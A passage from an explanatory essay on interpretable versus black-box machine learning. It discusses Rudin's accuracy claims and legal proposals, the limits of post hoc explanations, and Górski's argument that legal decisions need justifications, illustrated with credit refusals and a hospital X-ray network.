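Rudin also disputes that interpretable models are generally less accurate. COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to predict reoffending, needs more than 130 pieces of information. In data from one Florida county, three short rules about age, sex and previous offences were about as accurate as COMPAS. Requiring more information also makes data-entry errors more likely. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of 130-entry forms will contain at least one mistake.

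Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should prohibit black boxes wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a version in which the deployer must prove that no such model exists, and expects that black boxes would then rarely or never be used for these decisions. Rudin's milder proposal would only require organisations to report how accurate interpretable methods are for the same task.

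The evidence on accuracy comes mostly from tabular data whose columns are already meaningful. For images, Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains and that interpretability is harder to define, and claims only that some forms of interpretability need not reduce accuracy. The *HIVE* experiments showed that people can also struggle with interpretable image models. The intensive care team kept a deep network because of its performance, but reported no comparison with an interpretable model. Rudin's milder proposal would have required one, and it seems reasonable for hospitals to ask for one before they buy a model.

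The claim that explanations must be wrong applies to explanations that imitate the whole model. A statement about one experiment, such as "covering the marker lowers the score from 2 to −1", is incomplete but exactly true.

An interpretable replacement also can't explain decisions that an older network has already made, and a hospital with several networks in use needs a way to decide which to withdraw first. Rudin's proposals concern what organisations should deploy, so they don't rule out post hoc analysis for these purposes. Rudin even writes that an explained black box would have revealed that an X-ray network was picking up the word "portable", which indicated the type of equipment. That is too optimistic, because people in later experiments often missed shortcuts they did not suspect.

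### Justifying the decision

Even a completely faithful explanation may not give a rejected applicant what they need. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues that the law should require a justification of the decision and not just a technical explanation of how the system reached it. A justification gives reasons for accepting the decision: the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual rules, and an argument that connects them.

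Górski compares this with a court. A judge has to give reasons for a decision and can't simply write that an expert witness has decided the matter, though nobody expects the judge to describe which neurons fired. Likewise, a bank should not be able to simply cite a credit score as the reason for a refusal. If it tells an applicant that being 55 contributed 40% to the refusal, the applicant still doesn't know why the bank considers age relevant or whether it is allowed to use age this way.

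Others partly share this view. Bordt and colleagues report a broad consensus that the GDPR requires automated decisions to be justifiable, and in two of the six interviews about the loan, the experts asked for reasons as well as an account of how the model worked.

Someone could write a convincing justification that has nothing to do with the actual decision. Górski suggests that language models could draft justifications from the case file and the output of explanation methods, supported by a layer of logical rules, but acknowledges that these models can present false information as fact. People can do the same without a computer. The hospital could justify the toy network's result by pointing to the whitish area in the lungs, a respectable medical reason, without mentioning that the marker made the difference. The Court of Justice requires an account of the procedure actually applied, so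 a justification can't replace a faithful explanation.

The hospital should therefore find out what drove the network's result before anyone writes the justification. If it was a metal marker, a doctor has to examine the X-ray afresh, and the justification should rest on what the doctor finds.
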